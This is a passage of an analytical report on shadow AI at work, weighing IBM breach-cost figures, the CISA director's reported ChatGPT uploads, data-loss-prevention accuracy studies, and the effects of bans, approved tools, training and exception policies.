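The 43% is a share of organisations that had already had a breach, not of all employers. The study has no comparison group of organisations without breaches, so it cannot show that shadow AI makes a breach more likely. If a quarter or more of employees use unapproved tools, almost every large company has some shadow AI, whether or not it has had a breach.

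Ponemon's method also leaves out very small and very large breaches. The breaches in the previous edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records, and Ponemon looks for breaches of similar size each year. At one record per person, the New South Wales spreadsheet would have been too small to include, and a few contracting documents, like those uploaded at CISA, almost certainly would have been too. IBM's average is therefore a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary upload.

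The word "involving" makes IBM's percentages for shadow AI incidents less precise than they look. In the 2025 edition, IBM printed the question: "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" That year, 20% answered yes, 69% no, and 11% were unsure. A company could truthfully answer yes about an incident unrelated to the breach whose cost the researchers were estimating. It could also answer yes because an attacker had exploited an unapproved tool, even if no employee had uploaded a confidential file. IBM nevertheless wrote that the 20% had suffered a breach "due to" such incidents. If the researchers asked the same question in 2026, the 43% figure has the same weakness.

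The rise from 20% to 43% may not be a trend, because Ponemon recruits different organisations every year and more of them may now be looking for shadow AI.

The study's most direct evidence of harm is what organisations said about the incidents. In the 2026 edition, 49% of shadow AI incidents led to data loss or compromise, 42% disrupted operations and 35% damaged the organisation's reputation. More than one in five organisations paid a fine, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). These answers suggest that some incidents have serious consequences, but IBM does not name the organisations, so nobody outside the study can check what happened or how much an AI tool contributed.

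### Why the cost difference does not show a cause

Comparing $5.39 million with $4.99 million understates the gap, because the overall average already includes the shadow AI breaches. If those were 43% of the total, the others averaged

(4.99 − 0.43 × 5.39) ÷ 0.57 ≈ $4.7 million,

which makes the difference about $0.7 million, or 15%. That is close to the $670,000 that many articles still quote from the 2025 edition, but the older figure measures something else. It compares breached organisations that had a high level of shadow AI with those that had little or none, whether or not shadow AI played any part in the breach.

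Either difference could exist even if shadow AI added nothing to the cost of a breach. Location alone could produce it. The average breach in the United States cost $11.5 million in 2026. American organisations made up 11% of the 2025 sample, and if their share was the same in 2026, breaches elsewhere averaged about $4.2 million. Now suppose that 16.5% of the organisations with shadow AI incidents were American, but only 7% of the others. The two averages would be

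0.165 × 11.5 + 0.835 × 4.2 ≈ $5.4 million and 0.07 × 11.5 + 0.93 × 4.2 ≈ $4.7 million.

This reproduces the whole gap even if shadow AI has no effect. The percentages are invented, but they show that a small imbalance would be enough. IBM looks at each factor in isolation, so its method would not separate the effect of shadow AI from that of location. Company size poses the same problem, because a large company has more employees who might adopt an unapproved tool and usually more systems to repair after a breach.

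The cause could also run the other way, since the data would look the same if expensive investigations were what revealed shadow AI. A company that pays for months of forensic work is more likely to discover which AI tools its staff were using than one that closes its investigation after a week. The second company may never find out, and would then answer "no".

Shadow AI could plausibly raise the cost of a breach because, according to IBM, breaches involving it take longer to find and contain. In the 2025 edition they took 247 days, compared with 241 for all breaches. The six-day difference is small and could have the same alternative explanations as the difference in cost.

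The cost estimates are uncertain too. Interviewees marked each cost on a line, and the researchers extrapolated from those marks without using the companies' accounts. IBM cautions in the 2025 report that the sample was not scientific, so margins of error do not apply, and that it cannot tell how far omitted variables explain the results. A better study would compare organisations of similar size in the same country, or add up the bills that the AI tool specifically caused. Without such evidence, the $670,000 difference between the two groups does not establish that shadow AI adds that amount to the cost of a breach.

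### Harm that nobody notices

Some harm probably goes undetected. An upload only copies a file, so nothing goes missing, and the employer normally cannot see the provider's access records. A rival that obtained a confidential price would have good reason to keep quiet, and the company that lost the contract could blame many other things. Victims of identity fraud can rarely tell which of many past breaches exposed their date of birth. Employees may also hide their mistakes, especially after a warning like Samsung's, which threatened dismissal for breaking the rules.

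The public record is also skewed towards cases involving personal data, because privacy laws often require an organisation to notify regulators or the people affected. The cases in New South Wales and the Netherlands came to light this way. A company that loses control of its own source code or a draft contract often has no such duty. Samsung's leaks became public because a journalist found out about them.

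But the reasons harm could go unnoticed would apply equally if none had occurred. They limit how much we can conclude from the lack of known victims, but they are not evidence of hidden harm. If a vendor argues that this lack shows how stealthy the problem is, no evidence could count against that claim.

The more often harm would come to light, the more the lack of traced cases counts as evidence against it. Suppose that employers trace 5% of the uploads that cause damage. If 20 uploads had caused damage, the chance that none would have been traced is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 such uploads, the chance falls below 1%. The lack of traced cases therefore makes frequent damage unlikely, though there may still be occasional damage, unless employers trace far less than 5% or keep what they find secret.

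Harmonic Security counted 98,034 instances of sensitive data sent through free personal accounts in 2025 among its customers alone. If 1% of them had caused damage and employers had traced 5% of those, about 49 cases would have come to light inside those companies that year, and some would probably have reached a court or a newspaper. These rates are guesses, and companies do settle such matters quietly, but the known cases suggest that a single upload rarely causes damage. For an employer that holds health records, prevention may still be worth paying for, since one spreadsheet can contain thousands of people's data.

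## Can data-loss prevention stop sensitive uploads?

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software can stop an upload only if it can inspect the file, classifies the contents as sensitive and has a rule to block them. CISA's sensors evidently detected the director's uploads, yet at least some of the files seem to have reached OpenAI. The vendors who wrote about the case mostly blamed old software, but the public facts also fit other explanations.

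### How the software handles an upload

Suppose the procurement officer from the earlier example attaches the 20-page contract to a ChatGPT conversation. The employer can check the file at several points before it reaches ChatGPT. A program on the officer's laptop can inspect it when the officer selects it. A browser extension or company-managed browser can read both attached files and typed text. Both checks happen before the browser encrypts the data. *Shadow AI use creates security gaps, requiring technical enforcement*, a September 2026 trade-press brief from SC Media UK, describes managed browsers as an emerging way to monitor and block prompts, alongside device and network controls.

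All traffic from the office passes through a network gateway, but the browser encrypts the contract before it gets there. To read it, the gateway relies on a security certificate that the employer has installed on its computers, which makes the browser accept the gateway in place of ChatGPT's server. The gateway decrypts the upload and inspects it. If no rule forbids the upload, the gateway encrypts it again and sends it on to OpenAI.

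The employer can also connect DLP software to the cloud service and scan the chats saved in its business accounts. These scans usually find the contract after the provider has received it, and they do not cover personal accounts.

Each of these arrangements needs careful setup. Palo Alto Networks' *SaaS Security*, a page of instructions for one product, tells administrators to create a decryption rule, choose the data to look for, and apply the policy to ChatGPT. They must also turn on checks for content outside files, or the product will not prevent leaks to ChatGPT. A company could therefore have suitable software and still miss the contract because nobody had changed one setting.

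Once the software has the text, it can look for signs of sensitive content in four main ways:

- **Markings.** The software searches for a phrase such as "for official use only", or for a label in the file's properties. This is quick, but it works only if someone has marked the document. It also flags a harmless training manual that explains the marking.
- **Patterns.** A rule describes the form of the data, such as the 16 digits of a typical credit-card number. Many rules also require a word like "card" nearby, or run a checksum, a sum that genuine card numbers satisfy. A paragraph about a supplier's negotiating position has no such form.
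- **Fingerprints.** The employer registers the contract in advance, and the software stores short codes calculated from its passages. It can then recognise an unmarked copy or a pasted page, but not a contract that nobody registered or a summary in new words.
- **Trained classifiers.** A model learns from examples of sensitive and harmless text and gives each new text a score. The employer chooses the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more sensitive text and raises more false alarms.

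Besides logging a match, warning the officer or blocking the transfer, some software can remove the sensitive parts and send the rest. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, October 2026) describes how PayPal does this for the AI models its developers and applications use. PayPal's gateway looks for sensitive details using patterns and a detection model that runs inside the company. Depending on the project, it blocks the request, masks the details, or swaps them for realistic substitutes and puts the originals back into the reply. If the check cannot finish, the gateway does not send the request.

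Removing details can spoil the task. Sasidharan and colleagues give the example of a model that has to apply an age rule to a masked date. If the software instead replaces details such as prices, and the officer asks which bid is cheapest, the model could give a wrong answer that looks right.

### Why the CISA files may have got through

The public reports do not say which system raised the warnings at CISA, what triggered them or why the system did not stop the transfers. Grassley did not ask about this directly in his eight questions, though the internal review he requested might contain the answers.

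Several explanations fit what is known. The table lists each one with an assessment of whether a rule blocking uploads of sensitive files would have helped.

| Possible explanation | Would a blocking rule have helped? |
|---|---|
| The system could only raise alarms, or CISA had set it to do no more | Yes, if the system could recognise the files in time |
| CISA was testing a new rule in log-only mode | Yes, once the test was over |
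| The director's exception lifted the checks on content as well as the block on ChatGPT | Only if the exception had left the rule in force for him |
| The system warned the director and let him decide | Yes |
| The system blocked some files and missed others | Only for files it could recognise |
| CISA found the uploads later in stored records | Only if CISA had also checked files at the moment of upload |
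| The system reacted to the destination or the amount of data, without recognising the contents | Not without a way to recognise the contents |

All of these are plausible. PayPal, for example, first runs new controls in a "shadow mode" that records what they would have done without blocking anything. CISA could also have granted the director an exception that lifted too many controls, since it had already removed one block for him. Such an exception would fit the agency's statement that he used ChatGPT with "DHS controls in place" if those controls only monitored his use.

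If the alerts went off because the files were going to a normally blocked website, they would have done so whatever the files contained. They would therefore not show whether CISA's data-loss prevention (DLP) software could recognise a sensitive contract. However, the files were marked "For Official Use Only" (FOUO), and such markings are among the easiest things for DLP software to find.

### Nightfall's and Zecurion's arguments

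Nightfall's *The CISA ChatGPT Incident Makes the Case for AI-Native DLP* treats the first explanation as fact. The company, which sells DLP for AI tools, says CISA fell into a "detection-only trap" and that "detection without prevention is just expensive logging". It recommends blocking or redacting sensitive content before it leaves the employer's systems.

That advice is sensible if CISA's system could only raise an alarm. It would have made less difference if CISA had exempted the director from the content rules. The article offers no evidence about the system beyond the public reports, and it misdates the uploads to August 2024. It also undervalues detection. The system's warnings led to the meetings about what the director had uploaded, and an employer can ask the provider to delete a file only if it knows about the upload.

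Nightfall has a better argument about exceptions, which holds whichever system CISA had. It objects that security teams must either give someone blanket access or refuse it. Software can separate permission to use a tool from permission to send it particular data. At PayPal, for example, administrators can exempt named people from restrictions on AI models, while separate rules govern what data each project may send. Nobody has said whether CISA had a similar arrangement, which could have let the director use ChatGPT for public material while still blocking FOUO files.

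*When the Watchman Stumbles*, by Zecurion, another DLP vendor, argues that companies have spent years watching devices, email and USB drives, and now need to watch AI chatbots too. It does not complain that older products only detect. Its argument is reasonable general advice, and the special settings in Palo Alto Networks' instructions support it. CISA is an odd example, though, because its sensors detected the uploads to ChatGPT. This also counts against Nightfall's claim that older tools have a "blindspot" for AI.

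CISA may therefore have needed a different setting on its existing product, or a narrower exception, rather than a newer product.

### How well can software recognise sensitive text?

Researchers mostly report recall, the share of sensitive items that the software finds, and precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the software flags.

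Detection works best for identifiers with a regular form. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares a small detector that Hsu and Berlin built at Cisco with larger ones. They set every detector to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of identifier, then measured recall on synthetic text. On one dataset, their detector found 97.6% of credit-card numbers, while two competitors found 68.5% and 56.8%. On another, all three found more than 97%, so performance on one kind of text is a poor guide to performance on another.

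Recall also depends on what the researchers count as sensitive. On the first dataset, the same output from the Cisco detector had a recall for social security numbers of 92.3% under the researchers' labels but 23.7% under the dataset's original labels. The original labels included many strings that appeared with nothing in the sentence to show what they were. In one example, a person is told to bring "your YV9022888", which the dataset counts as a passport number. The detector will work much less well for an employer that wants such strings flagged than for an employer that doesn't.

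Names, addresses and health details are harder to detect. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested a detector that OpenAI released for removing personal data. In most types of personal-data text, it found 70% to 85% of the items, but only 31% to 54% of what it flagged was correct. The detector had to mark exactly the right characters, so an employer that only needs an alarm could expect somewhat better results. In English financial text, which is probably closer to a contract, it found 49% of the items.

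Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft that relies partly on patterns, scored lower than OpenAI's detector on every personal-data set Uppala used to compare them. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger gap between Presidio and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, such as health information and dates of birth, while Claude found 77%. Presidio can also produce many false alerts. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), it found about three-quarters of the personal details, but only about a quarter of its alerts were correct, because it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. A contract full of quantities and part numbers could trigger similar false alerts.

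Tools can look much better in their developers' own tests. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a combined precision and recall score of 98.7%, with no leaks, on its developers' set of 1,124 queries. Outside tests suggest that an employer should not expect the same results on its own prompts.

### Contracts and other confidential documents

All these figures concern personal data, but the CISA uploads were contracting documents, for which there is far less evidence. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, says no public test set of confidential text exists because organisations cannot publish their secrets, so he made 1,000 synthetic documents. A set of 48 patterns identified none of the 100 confidential ones as confidential, although it may have flagged some for other reasons. It also misclassified about 13% of the harmless documents.

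A language model that Dobrovolskyi had trained for the task identified all 100 confidential documents and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Four commercial models from 2025, which he gave instructions but no special training, wrongly flagged 22% to 63% of the harmless documents. Newer models may do better. His model had an advantage because it had learned the test's categories and more than half of its training data was synthetic, like the test. It processed only the first 6,000 characters of each document, or roughly three pages of the officer's contract, so it would have missed a confidential price on page 15.

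*Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on 16,000 leaked US diplomatic cables, using their official classifications. A simple classifier based on word frequencies was right 99.0% of the time when traces of the classification markings remained in the text, and 86.3% of the time on the set from which the researchers had removed those traces. BERT, an older language model that the researchers trained on the cables, found 86.7% of the sensitive ones. Its published precision implies that it also wrongly flagged about 8% of the non-sensitive ones.

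Marked documents are much easier to catch than unmarked ones. But Zainab and colleagues classed cables marked "For Official Use Only" as non-sensitive, so software that perfectly reproduced their labels would have let through the CISA files, which carried the same marking. An employer has to decide what it wants to protect before it can judge a detector's accuracy.

Evidence on ordinary business prompts is weaker still. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on synthetic prompts from healthcare, finance and other businesses. Simple pattern matching flagged 50% of the harmless prompts, and the paper's own tool flagged 79%, although the introduction claims less than 12%. The percentages imply that the test had only 28 harmless prompts, so the results show little more than the difficulty of the problem.

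None of these studies tested a commercial DLP product on employees' real prompts to a public chatbot. An employer will probably learn more by running a product on its own traffic in log-only mode and checking a sample of both the alerts and the prompts that triggered none.

### Should it warn or block?

Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false alarms when sensitive prompts are rare. Suppose a company's staff send 10,000 prompts a day, of which 1% are sensitive. The software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

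100 × 0.90 = 90 true alerts

9,900 × 0.02 = 198 false alerts

90 ÷ (90 + 198) ≈ 31%

Fewer than a third of the alerts are real, and ten sensitive prompts still get through. If each alert takes an analyst five minutes, reviewing all 288 takes 24 hours, or a full working day for three people.

If the software blocks every match, it interrupts 198 legitimate tasks a day. A warning takes the officer a few seconds to dismiss, and the officer may have a good reason to do so, for example that the employer has already published the document. But if half of the people with sensitive prompts ignored the warnings, warnings would stop only 45 of them, whereas blocking would stop 90. The CISA director, who had permission to use ChatGPT, might well have ignored a warning.

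The best choice depends on the error rates and on how common sensitive material is. The table shows the same example with one or both of these changed.

| Per 10,000 items | Sensitive items | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| BERT's error rates on the cables | 100 | 87 | about 800 | 10% |
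| 22% of items sensitive | 2,200 | 1,980 | 156 | 93% |

The 22% in the last row is Harmonic Security's figure for uploaded files, and it probably includes some false alarms. Still, if files contain sensitive data far more often than typed prompts do, blocking makes more sense for files. The software could block suspicious attachments but only warn about suspicious text in the chat box.

The second row is achievable for some kinds of data but easy to misread. Hsu and Berlin allowed 0.1% false alarms for each type of identifier. A detector for all 12 types in their study could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations, or about 119 of the 9,900 harmless prompts. A stricter threshold would also normally catch fewer sensitive prompts, but the row holds that number constant.

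An employer can also vary the response according to how strong the evidence is. An exact match to the fingerprint of a registered contract justifies a block, while a classifier's estimate may justify only a warning. Desai and colleagues propose a scheme of this kind, which blocks high-risk content, asks users to confirm medium-risk content and redacts the rest. It depends on the software identifying the type of data correctly. In the Cisco tests, one detector labelled a credit-card number as a phone number, so a company that blocks card numbers but only logs phone numbers would have let it through.

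Whatever its settings, DLP software can't stop an upload it doesn't monitor, such as one from a personal phone on a mobile network. Sensitive text that is unmarked and uses ordinary words remains difficult to detect, as does text in some languages. The Cisco detector found at least 97% of certain identifiers in six European languages but only 65% to 77% in Hindi and Telugu, even counting only the examples on which both sets of labels agreed. Sasidharan and colleagues claim only that DLP in PayPal's system "reduces exposure rather than guaranteeing" that nothing sensitive gets out.

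### The cost to employees' privacy

DLP software has to inspect a lot of text that is none of the employer's business to find the officer's contract. People ask chatbots about an illness, a divorce or a dispute with their manager, sometimes on a work computer. In the example, analysts who review every alert would read 198 harmless prompts a day, some of them personal. Health details are especially likely to appear in these alerts if the employer has set the software to look for health records.

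Zecurion wants employers to keep a clear log of what data goes to which AI service and who sent it, arguing that an organisation cannot assess the damage after an incident without one. That is largely true, and DHS would have needed such records to determine what the director had uploaded. But a log that contains the full text creates a second copy of any confidential contracts and private questions, which an attacker could steal or a manager could misuse.

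Dobrovolskyi points out that a cloud-based DLP service receives the documents the employer is trying to keep in-house. The employer may have a good contract with the DLP vendor, but it might have one with an AI provider too. Running the detector on the employer's own machines avoids sending the documents to the vendor, though the employer can still read the prompts.

European employers also face legal limits on monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a man whose employer had monitored his private messages on a work chat account. The court said judges should consider whether the employer told staff about the monitoring beforehand and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

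An employer can reduce the intrusion by recording only the type of data and the time of each alert, and keeping the text only in serious cases. A warning shown only to the officer is the least intrusive option, but it leaves the security team with no record of the upload if the officer ignores it.

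## Do approved tools and written policies change what employees do?

DLP software can only enforce rules that someone has written. DHS already had chatbot rules and its own chatbot before Gottumukkala asked for ChatGPT. The department's record since 2023 is a useful test of what such measures achieve, although DHS has not published the most informative numbers.

### How DHS came to block ChatGPT

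In October 2023, DHS began to let its staff use public chatbots for work. Eric Hysen, its chief information officer and chief AI officer, set the conditions in a memo. According to MeriTalk, employees could use only tools on a department list, which included ChatGPT and Claude 2, and only with information that was already public. They first had to complete training and get their supervisor's approval. DHS assessed each tool's security, privacy, legal problems and terms of service.

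The department added DHSChat in December 2024. In *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*, Boyce (2024), who directed the department's AI Corps, announced that all of the roughly 19,000 headquarters employees could use it, along with selected pilot users in ten of the department's agencies. Boyce wrote that DHSChat used the same technology as the commercial chatbots but ran in a secure environment, so staff could use it with non-public data. Headquarters employees now had a fairly simple choice between ChatGPT for public documents and DHSChat for the rest.

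DHS cut off the commercial tools in May 2025, Reuters reported in a story about Elon Musk's government-efficiency team, DOGE. Two unnamed sources said officials had suspected workers of improperly using the tools with sensitive data, according to the version InnovationAus published as *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*. Kilander (2025), in *Musk and DOGE expand use of Grok AI in government*, repeats the two sources' claim without independently confirming it. DHS did not answer Reuters' questions about the shutdown.

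If the sources were right, several of the measures that the experts recommended had already failed with at least some employees. DHS had a list of tools, a rule about data and compulsory training. But nobody has said how many people broke the rule. Thousands of employees were using the commercial tools, and a dozen offenders among them would be a good result for most workplace rules. Nobody has said whether the offenders had DHSChat, either. Outside headquarters, only pilot users had it at first, so other employees there may have had no approved chatbot for non-public documents.

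Staff of the Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, read about the ban in June. Murray (2025), in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, told them to stop using commercial tools for work immediately and to cancel any subscriptions. She named three government chatbots they could use instead: DHSChat, which had just opened to the whole Coast Guard, and two that belonged to the Army and the Air Force.

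DHSChat could do much of what people want from ChatGPT. Users could upload as many as 20 documents, save their chats and share a workspace with up to ten colleagues. Murray's list of permitted data included personal information, law-enforcement material and documents marked "For Official Use Only". Unless CISA had stricter rules, Gottumukkala could legitimately have put the same contracting documents into DHSChat.

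Cyber Security News reported that DHSChat keeps those documents on federal networks, but neither Boyce nor Murray explains how. An in-house chatbot typically sends each prompt to a copy of a model running on computers that the agency owns or controls under a contract, so the company that developed the model doesn't need to receive the text. A similar service, USAi, gives many agencies access to commercial models through a cloud environment that has passed a federal security review, according to FHFA's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2026). Keeping data on federal networks doesn't determine who inside the government may read it. For example, an official who shares a DHSChat workspace with ten colleagues could show a contract to someone with no work-related reason to see it.

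Gottumukkala joined CISA in the month of the shutdown and asked for ChatGPT soon afterwards. CISA gave him access within about two months of a department-wide decision to remove it, and the reported reason for that decision was the same mistake he is said to have made. His reason for wanting ChatGPT is not public, but he may have needed a feature that DHSChat lacked or preferred a product he already knew. An employer could address the first reason by improving the approved tool, but could do little about the second except refuse the request.

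### Does a ban drive use out of sight?

People who oppose bans usually argue, as DNV does, that employees without a controlled tool will use AI where the employer cannot see it. People who favour bans point to data that an employer must not lose even once, such as the health records of thousands of patients. Both can be right, because a ban's effect depends on what the people who ignore it do next.

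Suppose a company's employees would make 100 sensitive uploads to public chatbots in a year, all over the office network, and DLP software would stop 60 of them and miss 40. The company then blocks chatbots. If employees give up 70 of the uploads and make the other 30 on personal phones, the ban reduces the number that get out from 40 to 30. If they give up only 50, the other 50 get out through personal phones, and the security team sees none of them.

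On these assumptions, a ban reduces leaks only if it prevents a larger share of uploads than the software would have stopped. A company with no DLP software will have fewer leaks under any ban that some people obey, while a company with good software could have more. An approved tool makes a ban more likely to reduce leaks because it gives staff a permitted way to finish the task. The example leaves out the burden a ban puts on everyone who used chatbots harmlessly.

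Judging whether bans work requires knowing what share of uploads they prevent, and none of the organisations in the cases described earlier has published that figure. Samsung banned generative AI after its leaks but released no figures on what its engineers did afterwards. The survey in which two-thirds of office workers admitted secretly using banned tools suggests that employees often ignore bans, but it cannot show how many more would have used the tools without one.

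Netskope's records of the year in which companies bought managed accounts come closest to a before-and-after comparison for approved tools. For every 100 AI users at the start, its figures imply:

| | AI users | With personal apps | Without personal apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 78 | 22 |
| A year later | 300 | 141 | 159 |

The figures in the table could have come about without anyone switching from a personal account to a managed one. All 78 of the original personal users could have carried on, joined by 63 others, while 137 people started using AI because their employer gave them an account. The approved accounts may have kept some of those 137 from signing up privately, which would still be a benefit, but we can't tell from the table how many.

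DHS could have produced better evidence. It gave DHSChat to headquarters before other staff, and its network records should show visits to commercial chatbots. Before the shutdown, an analyst could have compared how those visits changed at headquarters and in offices that were still waiting. If visits had fallen only at headquarters, that would have been good evidence that an approved tool replaces public ones. The comparison would have missed chatbot use on personal phones, so an anonymous survey of both groups would also have been useful.

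Much of the US government has chosen to supply AI tools. Pentagon staff had tried DeepSeek in January 2025, and that December the Pentagon opened its own AI site with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for controlled unclassified information, a broad federal category of sensitive material. It later added ChatGPT and Grok, Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The Senate's technology office approved Gemini, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for staff, according to TechRadar. By summer 2026, millions of federal employees had used commercial models under government-wide deals, FedScoop reported. Even within DHS, the immigration agency ICE is planning a secure access point to language models, according to an agency document described by Wilkinson (2026) in *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*.

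These programmes show that officials will use approved AI tools in large numbers, but nobody in these reports measured whether the same officials stopped using personal accounts. For ordinary office work, supplying a tool still seems a better starting point than a ban, mainly because a ban does not help an employee with a deadline do the task. A firm block makes more sense for staff who handle data that could do great damage in a single upload, provided they also have somewhere safe to put it.

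### Training and the boss's example

DHS required training before anyone used a commercial chatbot, but officials later suspected misuse. Gottumukkala had presumably been trained too, since all federal employees learn how to handle sensitive documents, according to Cyber Security News. Neither fact proves that training is useless, because no one knows what the same people would have done without it.

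Stronger evidence comes from a different security problem, phishing. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho and colleagues ran an eight-month randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a large US healthcare organisation. They sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails and gave some of the people who fell for them different kinds of training. Trained employees failed later tests less often than untrained ones, but the difference was less than two percentage points. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

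Training could work better against shadow AI than against phishing, where the sender is trying to deceive the employee. Someone who pastes a contract into ChatGPT knows what the document is, and may only need a short lesson on which tools they can use for it. But training can only correct mistaken beliefs about the rules. If Wearn is right that people use unapproved tools under pressure to work faster, many of them already know they are breaking a rule. Employers would do well to use training to announce their rules and other measures to enforce them.

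Some research supports Wearn's call for leadership. In *Managing Employee Compliance with Information Security Policies*, Hu, Dinev, Hart and Cooke (2012) found from survey data that when top managers took an active part in security initiatives, employees had more favourable attitudes towards the rules, felt more strongly that others expected them to comply, and were more confident that they could. These beliefs were associated with a stronger intention to follow the rules.

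The study measured intentions, which people do not always act on. Employees who care about security may also be more likely to notice what their managers do about it, in which case some of the influence runs from employees' attitudes to their perceptions of managers. Managers who sponsor a security campaign may also break the rules in private. Wearn's advice is plausible and easy to follow, but this evidence does not show how many uploads a chief executive would prevent by following the rules.

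A leader's bad example may matter more for how it changes employees' view of the rules. If CISA staff knew that their director could use ChatGPT while they could not, they had a reason to see the block as negotiable. Nobody has reported that any of them acted on that reason.

### What official guidance asks of staff

US public bodies have adopted similar rules about data but quite different rules about tools. The table compares four sets of rules for ordinary users.

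| Source | Public chatbots | Sensitive data | Training | When unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeriTalk, on DHS, October 2023 | Listed tools only, with a supervisor's approval | Not in these tools | Required before use | Not stated |
| Murray, on the Coast Guard, June 2025 | Banned for work | In three named government tools | Optional sessions | Read each tool's rules of behaviour |
| Department of Energy, December 2025 | Depends on what each tool is approved for | Only in tools approved for that kind of data | Mandatory, with details due within six months | Ask a classification specialist, or else the chief AI officer or security chief |
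| Department of the Interior, February 2026 | Allowed, including personal accounts | Only in tools inside an approved "trust boundary" | Encouraged | Check the document's markings or ask for guidance |

The Interior Department's rules contrast most sharply with the ban at DHS. *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (McMaster, 2026) lets staff use public chatbots, even through a free personal account, as long as they enter nothing sensitive and no other guidance forbids it. Its examples of sensitive data include "procurement-sensitive materials", so the reported CISA uploads would probably have broken Interior's rules too. The policy is dated February 18, 2026, three weeks after Politico's report, but does not mention the case.

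An Interior official in Gottumukkala's position would not have needed an exception to open ChatGPT, and the rule about data would have applied to him from the first day. This approach avoids the ambiguity at CISA, where permission to use the tool may have looked like permission to use it for everything. The weakness is that McMaster leaves users to judge whether a document is sensitive. DHS relied on its users' judgement in the same way until May 2025, and its officials reportedly lost confidence in it.

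The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives staff more help with that judgement. Anyone unsure about a document must consult a specialist before entering it, and the department names whom to ask if the specialist is unavailable. It also tells staff to consider what their prompts reveal when combined. Ten harmless-looking questions about one contract may reveal as much as uploading it.

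None of the four has a published measure of whether staff complied. McMaster promises to review his policy using feedback, performance measures and incident reviews, which could eventually provide one for Interior.

### A policy that people can use

Suppose the procurement officer has 20 minutes to summarise a contract before a meeting. A policy will affect what the officer does only if it gives an answer within a minute or two. Under Interior's rules, the officer may first have to ask senior IT managers which side of the trust boundary a tool is on, and few people would do that for a summary.

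The U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools*, a one-page table, is a better model. It lists each approved chatbot with a link, its owner, its features and the types of data staff may enter. For example, a member with a document marked as sensitive security information could see that DHSChat accepts it and that this data type is not listed for the Army's chatbot. The guide's main faults are that it doesn't explain its abbreviations and that it refers readers elsewhere to learn which data each tool forbids.

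A company could put both on the same page, with examples close to the dividing line. For the officer's department, it might look like this:

| Tool | Data allowed | Allowed, for example | Forbidden, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal chatbot account | Published documents | A call for bids that is already on the company's website | The draft of next month's call |
| Company's business chatbot | Published and internal documents | The draft of next month's call | A bidder's confidential prices |
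| Chatbot on the company's own servers | The above, and bidders' documents | A bidder's confidential prices | An employee's medical record |

The examples matter because people often misjudge how sensitive dull documents are. DHS gave "pre-solicitation procurement documents, such as statements of work" as an example of sensitive information in its 2011 security directive. A new employee might think a statement of work is routine paperwork, but a supplier who saw it early would have an advantage over its competitors.

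Staff also need a quick way to ask for something not on the list. DHS's four-step review of each tool in 2023 was thorough, but an employee with an urgent task would not have waited for it. An employer could promise an answer within a day about entering a particular document into an approved tool, and take several weeks to assess a new tool. The Department of Energy uses a faster review for some short pilot projects, provided they involve no sensitive data or critical operations.

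Mistakes call for a different approach, because the officer is best placed to delete a contract from a personal account. An employer that threatens dismissal for every error, as Samsung did, gives the officer a reason to say nothing. A better rule would promise not to punish an employee who promptly reports an honest mistake, and would name a person to call. Neither Interior nor the Department of Energy makes that promise in its policy, though Energy wants training to cover how to report security incidents.

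The promise needs limits, or it would excuse anyone who confessed after getting caught. An employer could reserve penalties for people who hide an upload, repeat it after a warning, or do it for personal gain. It should state those penalties in advance and apply them at every rank. DHS already has graded penalties for mishandling FOUO documents, but nobody outside the department knows whether it applied any to Gottumukkala.

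### Exceptions for senior staff

Some requests for exceptions are reasonable. CISA's director, for example, might have needed to see for himself how ChatGPT answers a question the public is likely to ask it. Exceptions become a problem when they specify only a person and a tool. The table lists five things an approver should settle in writing, with an example for the fictional officer's boss and what is publicly known about CISA's decision.

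| Condition | Example for a head of procurement | The CISA exception |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare ChatGPT's summaries with those of the company's own chatbot | Not public |
| Permitted data | Ten published calls for bids, and nothing else | Not public |
| End date | Access stops automatically after 30 days | "Short-term", but with no public end date |
| Monitoring | DLP rules still apply, and the security team reviews alerts weekly | Sensors raised warnings, but the terms of the monitoring are not public |
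| Approver | The group's security chief, who does not report to the applicant | He asked CISA's own information office, and who approved the request is not public |

The Department of Homeland Security's *Sensitive Systems Policy Directive 4300A* of 2011 already set out how its agencies could get a temporary waiver from a security rule. The agency had to explain in writing why its mission required the waiver, how it would reduce the risk and how it would return to compliance. The agency's security chief approved the request and then sent it to the department's security chief, who normally granted waivers for no more than six months. Systems that held personal data also needed a privacy officer's approval.

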